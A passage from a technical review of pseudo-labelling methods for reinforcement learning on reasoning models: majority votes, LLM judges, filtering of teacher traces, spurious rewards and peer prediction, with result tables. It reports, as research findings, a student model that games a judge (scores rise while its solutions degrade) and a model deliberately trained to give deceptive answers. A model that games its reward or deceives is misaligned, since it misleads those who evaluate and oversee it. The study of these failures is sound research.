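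There were two sets of training questions. One was the original GSM8K training set, with 7,356 questions and human-written answers. The other, GSM8K-aug, has about 385,000 questions generated by GPT-4, with GPT-4's own solutions. The test scores were:

| Training questions | Source of reward | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 21.83% | 29.50% |
| GSM8K | True answers | 30.48% | 31.30% |
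| GSM8K | Judge | 29.19% | 37.00% |
| GSM8K-aug | Qwen3-8B's answers, without reasoning | 28.89% | 44.60% |
| GSM8K-aug | GPT-4's answers | 36.01% | 51.00% |
| GSM8K-aug | Judge | 33.13% | 44.70% |
| GSM8K-aug | Trained reranker | 32.98% | 46.30% |
| GSM8K-aug | Judge and reranker | 40.71% | 50.70% |

On the same GSM8K questions, training with the judge's labels gave a score within 1.3 points of training with the true answers on the GSM8K test, and 5.7 points higher on SVAMP. With the larger set, which had fifty times as many questions, training with the judge's labels gave higher scores on both tests. Most of that gain comes from the extra questions, and being able to use them is the main practical reason to choose labels that don't need an answer key.

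GPT-4's answers did better than the judge on both tests. On GSM8K, only the combination of judge and reranker beat these pseudo-labels, although Shen and colleagues write that the pseudo-labels fall short of their proposed rewards. The reranker is a separate 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained in advance to predict whether a GSM8K solution is correct. The 40.71% therefore depends indirectly on an answer key for GSM8K, the benchmark where the combination has its clearest lead. GPT-4's answers were slightly ahead of the combination on SVAMP and on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K.

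None of these pseudo-labels came from a vote. GPT-4's pseudo-labels were the answers from the one solution per question that came with the dataset. A majority vote over several GPT-4 solutions might have been more accurate. A vote by the student would probably have been far worse, since the starting model got fewer than a quarter of the test questions right.

Qwen3-8B served as both the judge and a source of answers. On GSM8K, its verdicts trained a better student than its answers did, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found with their 72-billion-parameter teacher. This is probably because Qwen3-8B had to answer without reasoning, and only 49% of those answers matched the dataset's labels. A teacher may well be more useful as a source of answers if it can work through the problem first, and more useful as a judge if it has to respond at once.

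Training on labels that were wrong about half the time still raised GSM8K accuracy by seven points and SVAMP accuracy by fifteen. The form of the reward may partly explain this. Under the usual scheme in these experiments, a program that ran but gave the wrong number earned 0.1, and a program that crashed earned nothing, so the student could learn to write programs that run even from questions with a wrong label.

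The judge also did well on competition problems. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, on AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and tested it on problems from the next three years, with 32 attempts per problem. The judge was the newer Qwen3.5-9B.

| Reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.2% | 16.5% | 11.5% |
| True answers | 10.7% | 15.1% | 11.0% |
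| Judge, same problems | 12.0% | 16.9% | 12.7% |
| Judge, with 14,110 more problems | 15.5% | 18.3% | 13.0% |
| Judge and true answers together | 16.7% | 20.7% | 15.2% |

Each year has only 30 problems, so the judge's lead of one or two points over true answers on the same problems is weak evidence. A graded score has one plausible advantage over an answer key on problems this hard. If all seven traces in a group are wrong, the answer key rewards them equally and the student learns nothing, but a judge can still favour the better attempts.

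The two kinds of label worked better together than either did alone. When training used no true answers, some runs on grade-school problems collapsed. In those runs, the judge's scores rose while the student stopped writing proper solutions.

### Votes by other models

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested whether the votes should come from the student or from other models, whose mistakes are likely to overlap less. Averaged over five benchmarks, the correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 for models from four different companies.

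Unanimous votes among models from different companies produced very precise labels in mathematics. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 agreed on 85% of MATH-500 problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On GPQA, they agreed on only 13% of the questions (26 in total), and 77% of those answers were marked right. Two of the six answers marked wrong were correct but in an unexpected format. In one of the four real errors, every model gave an enthalpy per mole where the answer key had it per gram.

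For the training experiment, Liu used smaller models. The student wrote eight traces for each of 6,000 GSM8K questions. Liu kept up to two traces per question that matched the label and fine-tuned the student on them. The label was the student's own majority answer, the consensus of three other open models, or the true answer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Label | 1.5B student, MATH-500 | 1.5B student, GSM8K | 7B student, MATH-500 | 7B student, GSM8K |
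|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own vote | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Other models' vote | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| True answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, the other models' vote gave most of the improvement on MATH-500 that true answers gave, and three times as much as the student's own vote. All three voters were larger than this student, so they may have helped both by being better at mathematics and by making different errors. Liu attributes the result to the less correlated errors, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

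The advantage mostly disappeared with the 7-billion-parameter student. Liu writes that the other models' vote matched or beat the student's own on every benchmark, but the published figures put the student's own vote slightly ahead on MATH-500 and GPQA. With only one training run per label, neither difference means much. Even the smaller student's three-point gap is only 15 problems out of 500. A third student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already scored 76% on MATH, and none of the labels improved it, not even the true answers, so comparing labels on a student like that would make any two kinds look equivalent.

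In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared votes with a reward model, a grader that reads a response and outputs a single score. They trained Llama 3 8B on preference pairs in which the better response was the one whose answer had the most votes, and they gave more weight to pairs with a wider vote margin. On GSM8K and MATH, these pairs improved the model much more than pairs chosen by the reward model, and nearly as much as pairs chosen using the true answers. However, a general-purpose reward model is trained mainly to predict what kind of response people prefer, so this result doesn't show that votes would beat a strong teacher that works through the mathematics.

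### A case where votes beat the true answers

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads images was trained to be a judge. It performed better when trained with majority labels than with an answer key.

For each question with a short answer, the original model wrote 16 responses. In one version of the experiment, if at least five responses agreed on the most common answer, the researchers paired it with a randomly chosen different answer. In the other, they used the answer key to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The current judge then compared the two answers in both orders and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers kept the reasoning only if the judge preferred the supposedly better answer both times. They fine-tuned the judge on this reasoning, then repeated the process.

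After a few rounds, the version based on votes scored 8.6% higher on average on the reasoning part of one benchmark for judges, and 9.5% higher on the visual questions in another. The researchers' main explanation is that the judge agreed with the vote-based pairs more often, so more of its reasoning passed the filter, leaving more examples to train on. To test this, they cut the vote-based set to the size of the other one in each round, and found that the vote-based version's lead shrank but didn't disappear.

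The researchers hypothesize that the remaining gap arises because a judge can choose the right answer for a bad reason. In their example, one response adds an extra zero when copying a string of digits from an image. The judge correctly prefers the other response, but only because it describes the font and layout. Filtering by the final verdict has this weakness in both versions, since neither checks the reasoning. The weakness therefore doesn't explain why votes would do better.

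Even after matching the sizes, the two rules select different questions. With the answer key, a question qualifies if at least one of the 16 responses is right and at least one is wrong, so the training set can include questions that the model almost always fails. The voting rule requires five matching responses, which favours questions that the model answers consistently. A model probably writes more useful comparisons on questions that it understands. If so, the experiment shows the benefit of training on suitable questions, not that votes are better labels. Using both kinds of label on the same questions would show whether votes are better.

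Lowering the threshold from five matching responses to three used more training data but led to similar final performance.

### Filtering a teacher's traces

In all the experiments so far, the student wrote the labelled traces or answers. Many reasoning models instead learn by imitating a teacher's traces, and the labels determine which traces to include.

In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find a good recipe for reasoning training data. For each variant, they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. The filters they tried included verification by a language model and agreement with the majority answer. None of the filters significantly improved on leaving the answers unfiltered.

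This is why the final recipe has no verification step. At each stage, Guha and colleagues chose the option with the best average score, so they would have kept a filter only if its benefit outweighed the loss of the discarded traces. For an earlier dataset of 114,000 examples, they had discarded traces with wrong answers, using answer matching for mathematics and unit tests for code. The final dataset has 1.2 million examples, and the model trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, reached 53% on AIME 2025, 15 points more than a comparable model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces.

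One plausible explanation is that the student learns a way of working from these traces more than particular answers. A long trace that ends in a wrong number can still contain many sound steps, attempts and checks. In the same experiments, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 even though it scored lower on the target benchmarks, which fits this explanation. Conversely, the traces by Lee and colleagues that start from the answer were all correct but still damaged the student.

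Filtering out a teacher's wrong answers also makes the training set easier, because the teacher makes most of its mistakes on hard questions. Training on fewer hard problems may cancel out what the student gains from cleaner labels.

The result doesn't directly apply to reinforcement learning. A wrong label in fine-tuning adds a flawed example to a large set of mostly good ones, whereas a false majority in GRPO also penalises any correct traces in the group.

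### What an improved student shows about its labels

If labels that are wrong half the time can still produce large gains, then an improved student is poor evidence of accurate labels. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this most clearly in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on rewards that ranged from correct to meaningless and measured the improvement on MATH-500:

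| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Match with the true answer | 29.1 |
| Match with the majority answer | 27.1 |
| Match with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The team took majority votes on the training problems, kept only the problems where the vote was wrong, and rewarded traces that reached the wrong answer the vote had chosen. These labels had zero precision, yet they improved the student almost as much as ordinary majority votes did, so the student's improvement alone is a poor measure of label precision.

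The main explanation is that training brought out abilities the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run, and it is more accurate when it writes code. Under random rewards, the share of traces with code rose from about 65% to over 90%. Random rewards can have this effect because the way GRPO limits the size of each update tends to favour behaviour that is already common. Llama and OLMo models lacked such a helpful habit and generally didn't benefit from the meaningless rewards.

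Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a further cause in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word more than half the time. It had probably seen the problems in its original training, so even a poor reward might help it recall the answers. They then trained Qwen models on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved accuracy on these, but random and wrong rewards did not.

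The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows signs of the same problem. They trained on MATH and used two Qwen models. One of their baselines rewards a trace for low entropy in its final answer, which means for being confident, with no check on whether the answer is right. Its gains on the nine-benchmark average can be compared with those from votes and true answers:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
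|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | +9.6 | −0.3 | +11.7 |
| Majority vote | +8.7 | +2.9 | +11.9 |
| True answer | +11.6 | +3.5 | +14.4 |

Rewarding confidence alone improved the Qwen models about as much as rewarding agreement with the majority vote, so most of the vote's gain on those models doesn't depend on its labels being right. Rewarding confidence did not improve Llama, so the vote's gain of 2.9 points there is better evidence that its labels carried useful information. This makes Llama the most informative of the three students for comparing labels, and its scores with the judge and with the vote differed by 0.04 points.

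## What to do when no answer passes the threshold

The 16 traces for problem B ended in six answers, with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 votes. The leading answer has a 0.3125 share of the votes, so at a threshold of 0.5 the problem gets no label. What to do with the problem depends on why the votes were scattered.

### Why the leading share is low

The most obvious cause is a hard question. If the student has no reliable method, its traces go wrong in different places and end in different numbers. The right answer may be one of the six or missing.

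Another cause is chance variation in a small sample. An answer with a true share of 0.6 gets fewer than eight of 16 votes 14% of the time, so some questions just below the threshold would pass if sampled again. It gets five or fewer only 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for problem B.

An ambiguous question can also split the vote. For example, the question "How many ways can six people sit around a table?" has the answer 720 if the chairs are numbered, 120 if rotations count as the same arrangement, and 60 if mirror images do too. The reasoning in every trace may be correct for the interpretation it uses, and sampling more traces only measures the split more precisely.

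The other two causes come from how the votes are counted. Traces that hit the length limit have no final answer, and including them in the total lowers every answer's share. This can affect many traces. When Yan and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 before any training, it scored 38.9% with a limit of 10,240 tokens and 51.9% with 15,360, presumably because the lower limit had cut off many traces.

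A program may also count two forms of one answer separately. If problem B's five votes are for 1/3 and its four votes are for 0.333, the answer really has nine of the 16 votes, and the problem passes. Merging equivalent answers and repairing the parser need no new traces, so they are worth trying first.

### Dropping the question or marking every trace wrong

If a question is still undecided, the simplest response is to drop it. This adds no wrong labels, but it raises the share of easy questions in the training set. Suppose a set has 600 easy questions, of which 90% pass the threshold, and 400 hard ones, of which 25% pass. The labelled set then has 540 easy questions and 100 hard ones, so the hard share falls from 40% to 16%.

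In reinforcement learning, a question with no answer above the threshold may still get one later, because the student usually sees each question several times. When Yan and colleagues used a threshold to train Qwen2.5-3B on AMC competition problems, the proportion of positive labels rose over time.

A trainer could instead mark every trace wrong. At most one of problem B's six answers is right, so this mislabels at most five traces. Accepting the leading answer can do better or much worse:

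| Votes for the right answer | Traces mislabelled if all are marked wrong | Traces mislabelled if the leading answer is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |

In GRPO, marking every trace wrong has the same effect as dropping the question, because all the rewards equal the group's mean and the labels produce no update. The mislabelled traces do harm in other uses. For example, a verifier trained on them would learn to reject correct solutions, and an accuracy estimate that counts undecided questions as wrong would be too low.

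### Accepting a weak majority in GRPO

TTRL accepts the leading answer however few votes it has. In GRPO this is costly because of the division by the group's standard deviation. If a fraction $f$ of the traces earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is $f$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Each trace marked right therefore gets the weight

$$\hat A^{+} = \frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}},$$

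and each trace marked wrong gets $-\sqrt{f/(1-f)}$. In a group of 16 traces:

| Share marked right, $f$ | Weight on each trace marked right | Weight on each trace marked wrong | Sum of positive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 0.3125 (problem B) | 1.48 | −0.67 | 7.4 |
| 0.375 | 1.29 | −0.77 | 7.7 |
| 0.625 (problem A) | 0.77 | −1.29 | 7.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 6.9 |

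A trace in a majority of two gets more than four times the weight of a trace in a majority of 12. This makes sense when the labels come from an answer key, because the student should learn from rare correct solutions to hard problems. When the labels come from votes, a small $f$ also means weak evidence that the label is right, and Yan and colleagues warn that a few wrong traces can then have an outsized effect on the model.

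The effect looks less extreme for whole groups. The positive weights add up to $16\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so the majority of two has about three quarters as much total influence as the majority of 12. Problem B has 96% as much as problem A, even though the vote on A is far more convincing.

Giving weak majorities a smaller reward doesn't help by itself, because the size of a reward matters only in comparison with other rewards in the group. If the traces marked right earn 0.3 instead of 1, the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks in proportion and the weights stay the same.

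*PaceReasoner* uses such a comparison. It trains a model to answer without reasoning, guided by the answers from the model's own long traces. It rewards each response for matching the vote among the long traces and for matching a wider vote among all responses. The weight on the first vote is the leading answer's margin divided by the number of long traces, multiplied by the fraction of training completed. At the end of training, this would be 6/16 = 0.375 for problem A and 1/16 = 0.0625 for problem B. If there is a tie or there are too few long traces, only the wider vote counts.

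This keeps every question, but the wider vote includes the short answers, which are usually less accurate. If both votes choose the same answer, the weighting changes nothing, and a weak majority counts in full. *PaceReasoner* doesn't report a test of what the weighting adds.

### Sampling more traces

Sampling more traces helps if the original sample was unlucky. By the earlier estimate, problem B would need 572 traces just to separate the first two answers, and the one with more votes might still be wrong.

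In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, each of three models wrote eight more traces per competition problem after the original 16. Where the first vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new traces agreed on that wrong answer in 31% of cases and on a different answer in 4.5%. In 60% no answer got five votes, and in the rest too few traces gave a usable answer. When a question is undecided because the model lacks a good method, sampling more traces mostly leaves it undecided.

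A larger vote doesn't reliably improve training either. Yan and colleagues ran TTRL with 32 voting traces per question and again with 64, when they also doubled the number of traces used for training. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 33.1% to 34.6% for Qwen2.5-3B and fell from 41.6% to 41.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

A vote over only a few calls can leave a question undecided even when there are few possible answers. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. They counted it as an error if three calls returned three different labels. Across four models and 93 contracts, voting over three calls changed accuracy by −1.0 to +0.4 percentage points and cost three times as much as a single call.

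The main obstacle was repeated errors rather than ties. Questions on which a model gave the same wrong label in all 12 calls accounted for 42% to 74% of its errors. Because the calls agreed on these questions, the result is little evidence of what extra calls would do for a question like problem B.

### Penalising the rare answers

Even if nobody can tell which of problem B's answers is right, the two with one vote each are probably wrong. Yan and colleagues built selective-complementary reinforcement learning (SCRL) around this idea. An answer gets a positive label only if its share of the votes is at least 0.375 and exceeds the runner-up's share by more than 0.125. It gets a negative label if its share is below 0.125 and the model's uncertainty was unusually high in the traces that led to it.

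One method measures uncertainty by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over each trace. An answer counts as uncertain if its traces have at least the average entropy for that question. This is meant to protect a rare but correct answer that the model reached with confidence.

A positively labelled answer gets a reward equal to its vote share $p$. A negatively labelled answer gets $p - 0.125$, which is below zero, and unlabelled answers get zero. A small adjustment then favours answers with lower entropy.

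On problem A, the leading answer has a share of 0.625 and a lead of 0.375, so it gets a positive label. If both single-vote answers are uncertain and the entropy adjustment is left out, GRPO gives the ten leading traces a weight of +0.77, the four traces in second place −1.22, and the other two −1.42. These weights are almost the same as those from an ordinary majority vote.

Problem B gets no positive label. Its two single-vote answers have shares of 0.0625 and can be labelled negative, but the two-vote answer, with a share of exactly 0.125, cannot. If both single-vote answers are uncertain, their traces get −2.65 each and the other 14 get +0.38. SCRL then slightly reinforces four different answers, at least three of them wrong, instead of strongly reinforcing one.

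If neither single-vote answer is uncertain, only the entropy adjustment remains, and GRPO scales it up to full-sized weights. SCRL therefore still trains on such a question, pushing the model towards whichever answers it gave most confidently.

### Gains and losses from SCRL

Yan and colleagues trained each model on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then scored it on the same questions. With 32 voting traces, the results were:

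| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL | Qwen2.5-3B, TTRL | Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 16.8% | 26.9% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| AMC | 65.7% | 66.9% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| MATH-500 | 85.7% | 85.6% | 66.9% | 68.2% |
| Minerva | 14.5% | 41.6% | 31.6% | 29.5% |
| GPQA | 25.5% | 25.4% | 25.0% | 25.7% |

SCRL's average lead over TTRL on the larger model is 7.7 points, but most of it comes from Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems on which TTRL's training broke down. Without Minerva, the lead is 2.8 points. The AIME gain is large, but the test has only 30 problems. When the researchers doubled the number of traces, SCRL's AIME score fell from 26.9% to 22.8%, and its lead there shrank from 10.1 points to 3.8.

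The smaller model did worse with SCRL on Minerva, by 2.1 points with 32 voting traces and 4.0 with 64. Yan and colleagues say its votes scatter because it lacks the physics knowledge and because the program counts correct answers separately when they differ in rounding or form. As a result, few questions get a positive label. Better answer matching might recover some of this loss without changing the training method.

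To see which parts of SCRL matter, they removed them one at a time from the runs with Qwen2.5-3B:

| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.9% | 23.2% |
| TTRL | 2.6% | 39.4% |
| SCRL | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| SCRL, always accepting the leading answer | 3.9% | 41.8% |
| SCRL without negative labels | 1.2% | 37.7% |
| SCRL, penalising every rare answer | 3.6% | 39.3% |
| SCRL with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 5.1% | 39.8% |

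The version without negative labels still does not reward weak majorities, and it did worse than TTRL on both tests. So withholding that reward was not enough here, and the trainer also needed another training signal to replace it. The AIME scores are noisy, since 1.2% is about six right answers out of 480 and 8.4% is about 40, but this version also did worse on AMC.

The entropy adjustment may matter as much as the thresholds. With 64 voting traces, removing it lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2025 from 22.8% to 19.0%, the same as TTRL's. The model's AMC score fell from 68.5% to 64.4%, below TTRL's 68.1%. Doubling the adjustment lowered the scores about as much as removing it. Either the method needs careful tuning or these scores vary a lot between runs.

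The required lead is hard to tune without an answer key, because comparing scores at different settings requires the correct answers. Raising the lead from 0.0625 to 0.25 improved the AIME score from 18.8% to 22.6% but lowered the AMC score from 68.8% to 65.6%. A stricter rule seems to suit harder questions.

Yan and colleagues also checked the labels during training on AMC. SCRL's positive labels were more accurate than TTRL's, especially early on. Its negative labels were almost all correct, but this is less impressive because most rare answers are wrong anyway. Correct traces had lower average entropy than wrong ones on all four mathematics benchmarks (0.208 against 0.288 on AIME 2024). This gives only limited support for SCRL's use of entropy, because the averages mix easy and hard questions, while SCRL compares answers to a single question.

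The evidence that SCRL preserves variety is stronger. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 67.5% of AMC problems at least once in 16 attempts. After training on AIME 2025, it solved 54.2% with TTRL and 60.2% with SCRL.

### When a proof checker cannot confirm the majority

JURY-RL, which rewards the majority answer only after a formal proof, faces a similar decision whenever the proof fails. Chen and colleagues compared four fallbacks, and these are the averages over their nine benchmarks:

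| Reward when the proof fails | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| A randomly chosen answer | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| The majority answer | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Residual reward | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |

This tests unverified majorities, which can be strong. Seven of eight traces may agree on an answer that the prover can't confirm, while an answer with three votes may pass.

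The residual reward excludes the majority answer and ranks the remaining traces by how many of the others agree with them. On problem B, the four traces with the second most common answer each get a weight of +1.31 after GRPO's normalisation. Traces whose answers have three, two and one votes get +0.23, −0.85 and −1.93, and those with the majority answer get −0.07. The rule therefore moves most of the reward to the second most common answer and barely penalises the majority answer.

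The runner-up is seldom right, at least early in training. Before training, when Qwen2.5-7B's majority answer was wrong, usually none of its eight traces was right. So the residual reward must have gone to wrong answers on most of the problems where it applied. If it helps, it probably does so by keeping the student's answers varied, which is also part of Chen and colleagues' explanation. In their runs with Qwen3, the number of different answers per problem stayed high with JURY-RL but quickly collapsed with majority voting.

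They conclude from the third row that rewarding an unverified majority speeds up this collapse. But by the formula in their paper, this fallback is the same as ordinary majority voting, because traces with the most common answer earn a reward of 1 whether or not the proof succeeds. Yet their separate majority-vote runs scored 4.4 and 7.3 points higher than the fallback runs on the two Qwen models. Unless the two setups differ in a way they didn't report, those gaps are between runs with identical rewards.

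Runs that collapse probably vary more than stable ones, so the noise in the other rows may be smaller. Still, the residual reward's lead of 0.7 to 1.9 points over no reward is not firm evidence that it is worth the added complexity. Giving no reward did at least as well as the majority fallback on all three models, so dropping the question is a reasonable default.

### Asking a judge about undecided questions

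A judge can pick the right answer only if it is among the candidates. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, the right answer was among them for 43% of wrong majority votes (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). This figure includes confident errors, and it may be higher for scattered votes, which offer more candidates.

More candidates also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the hypothetical judge from earlier, which accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, grades problem B's six answers separately and makes its errors independently. If one answer is right, the judge accepts that answer and no other only 29% of the time. If none is right, it accepts at least one wrong answer 74% of the time. Asking the judge to choose one answer from a list prevents it from accepting two, but the list needs a "none of these" option.

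The main experiments in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* replaced the majority answer when enough of eight new responses agreed on a different one. The new responses came from the same model's reasoning, from running programs the model wrote, or from a second model. A replacement is a *rescue* if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a *regression* if it does the reverse.

Programs worked well. When five of eight had to agree, they produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. When six had to agree, they produced 2.59 rescues per 100 cases and no regressions. When all eight had to agree, they overrode answers on only eight different questions.

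Helper models more accurate than the original model produced more rescues, 9.04 per 100 cases when five of eight responses had to agree. But anyone with a more accurate model could use its answers directly. Help from Qwen3-30B raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 83.6%, while a vote over the same eight Qwen responses alone was right 84.0% of the time. Helpers less accurate than the original model changed accuracy by between −1.19 and +0.52 points.

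These overrides applied to all questions. Some smaller tests covered only samples with less than 80% agreement, which are closer to undecided questions. In one, GPT-OSS-120B received the problem and the smaller DeepSeek model's five leading answers, and chose one. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on the test questions but fell by 1.1 on the development questions.

Asking the original model to check its own candidates helped less. Accuracy rose by 0.1 points under a strict rule that required the model to reject the leading answer and accept one alternative in every call. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model wrote new solutions after seeing the candidates, and the vote changed only if all the new solutions favoured the same alternative. All 13 changes replaced a wrong answer with the right one, but 353 samples had qualified for correction, so a strict rule may be precise and still leave almost every undecided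 question unresolved.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues report much larger gains from letting the student choose its own label. Their method, SR-TTRL, groups the traces by final answer and summarises one trace from each group. The student picks the most plausible of these, and its answer becomes the pseudo-label. Problem B would have six candidates, and an answer with one vote would make up as much of the candidate pool as the answer with five.

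With this method, Qwen3-8B improved from 29.1% to 55.8% on AIME 2024, 9.1 points more than with standard TTRL. That lead amounts to fewer than three problems out of 30, though Wu and colleagues also report better results on other benchmarks and models. A small advantage in choosing labels could accumulate over many training steps, which may explain why self-checking looks better here than in the one-off corrections. The student still has to choose one of the candidate answers as the label, even when all of them are wrong.

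### When every answer is different

In translation, summarisation or essay writing, two outputs almost never match word for word. Among 64 translations of a paragraph, the most common may appear only once, and a share of 1/64 is too low to pass any useful threshold on exact matches.

Semantic voting replaces the vote count with a measure of similarity. Jiang and colleagues turn each output into a vector with a small language model and group the vectors into clusters. They keep the largest cluster and score each output in it by its average similarity to the others. The outputs with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair, and the student learns to favour the higher-scoring one.

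Semantic voting was tested on six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Scores improved in nearly every case, though often by little. On German-to-English translation, it raised Qwen 7B from 16.4 to 20.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Pairs chosen by the model's own grades gave 18.3, and pairs chosen by low entropy gave 7.3. Low-entropy pairs worked better than semantic voting for Llama 3B, but both they and self-grading failed badly for some other models. Building the pairs by semantic voting took 0.1% to 5% as long as with the other two methods.

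Jiang and colleagues also trained on reversed pairs to check that the labels carried information. In nearly all cases, this made the models worse than they were before training. The control is useful because training on wrong labels improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost as much as training on majority votes did.

A high score means that an output is typical, and typical translations are often good. But an unusual, valid proof would score badly, and a common mistake would score well. The score also provides no way to abstain when the outputs disagree. Abstaining when the largest cluster's share falls below a threshold would bring back ordinary voting with looser matching. Under GRPO, rewarding outputs by the size of their cluster was steadier than using the similarity scores directly.

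Peer prediction, a technique from economics, scores an answer by how much it helps someone predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates the probability of answer $A_t$ before and after reading answer $A_s$. The score of $A_s$ is

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t),$$

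added up over the other answers and any further experts. If reading $A_s$ raises the probability of $A_t$ from 0.02 to 0.10, that pair contributes $\log 5 \approx 1.6$. The expert doesn't have to know which answer is right. The reasoning behind the method is that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who made a mistake can't as easily predict the right solution.

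Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, then tried to restore its accuracy with preference pairs chosen by peer prediction. A 135-million-parameter expert was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy, and it did better than a 7-billion-parameter judge. But the same training hardly changed an ordinary Llama model, so the evidence concerns deliberate deception more than honest mistakes.

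The method also needs many comparisons. Sixteen traces make 256 ordered pairs for each expert, while a judge would grade only 16 traces. Its guarantee of honesty applies only when participants act separately. Even without collusion, traces from one student can share a mistake because the same weights produced them, and each wrong trace then makes the others easier to predict.

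## How labels change when a model is trained on them repeatedly

In test-time reinforcement learning, a majority vote over the student's answers determines which traces are rewarded. Training on those rewards changes the student's later votes, so the labels change during training. An answer that starts with a third of the votes can end with nearly all of them, without any new evidence about whether it is correct.

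### Three rounds of a wrong majority

The numbers in this example are invented. A student faces a question like problem B, where the leading answer has 5 of 16 votes and is wrong, the right answer has 4, and the rest scatter. Each round of training triples the odds of the rewarded answer against all the others combined, while the others keep their relative sizes. (A round stands for many small updates.)

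| | Share of wrong leader | Share of right answer | Traces marked correctly | Chance that 16 traces contain no right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.31 | 0.25 | 44% | 1% |
| After round 1 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 27% | 7% |
| After round 2 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 13% | 31% |
| After round 3 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 5% | 64% |

A vote-share threshold of 0.5 rejects this label before training and accepts it after one round. The rule in SCRL, Yan and colleagues' method, also requires a lead over the runner-up, but it gives the same results. After three rounds, even a threshold of 0.9 accepts the label, and the vote share no longer reflects how unsure the student was at the start.

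Applying the threshold from the first round helps, but a wrong answer can still pass it by chance. One with a true share of 5/16 gets at least eight of 16 votes about 9% of the time, while the right answer, with a share of 0.25, does so less than a third as often. If the question comes up ten times in training, the wrong answer has a 62% chance of reaching eight votes at least once, and the update that follows makes it more likely to do so again.

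The loop reinforces right and wrong answers in the same way. If the five votes had been for the right answer, the same three rounds would have raised its share to 0.92.

### The first experiments

Zuo and colleagues mostly saw the loop run in the good direction. They trained each model on a benchmark's questions without the answers, for 10 episodes on MATH-500, 30 on AMC and 80 on AIME 2024, and then scored it on the same questions. These are the accuracies before and after:

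| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The most striking result, from Qwen2.5-Math, is also the least informative because random rewards improved that model a great deal too. Llama's average gain of 8.2 points is better evidence that a model learned something from the votes themselves.

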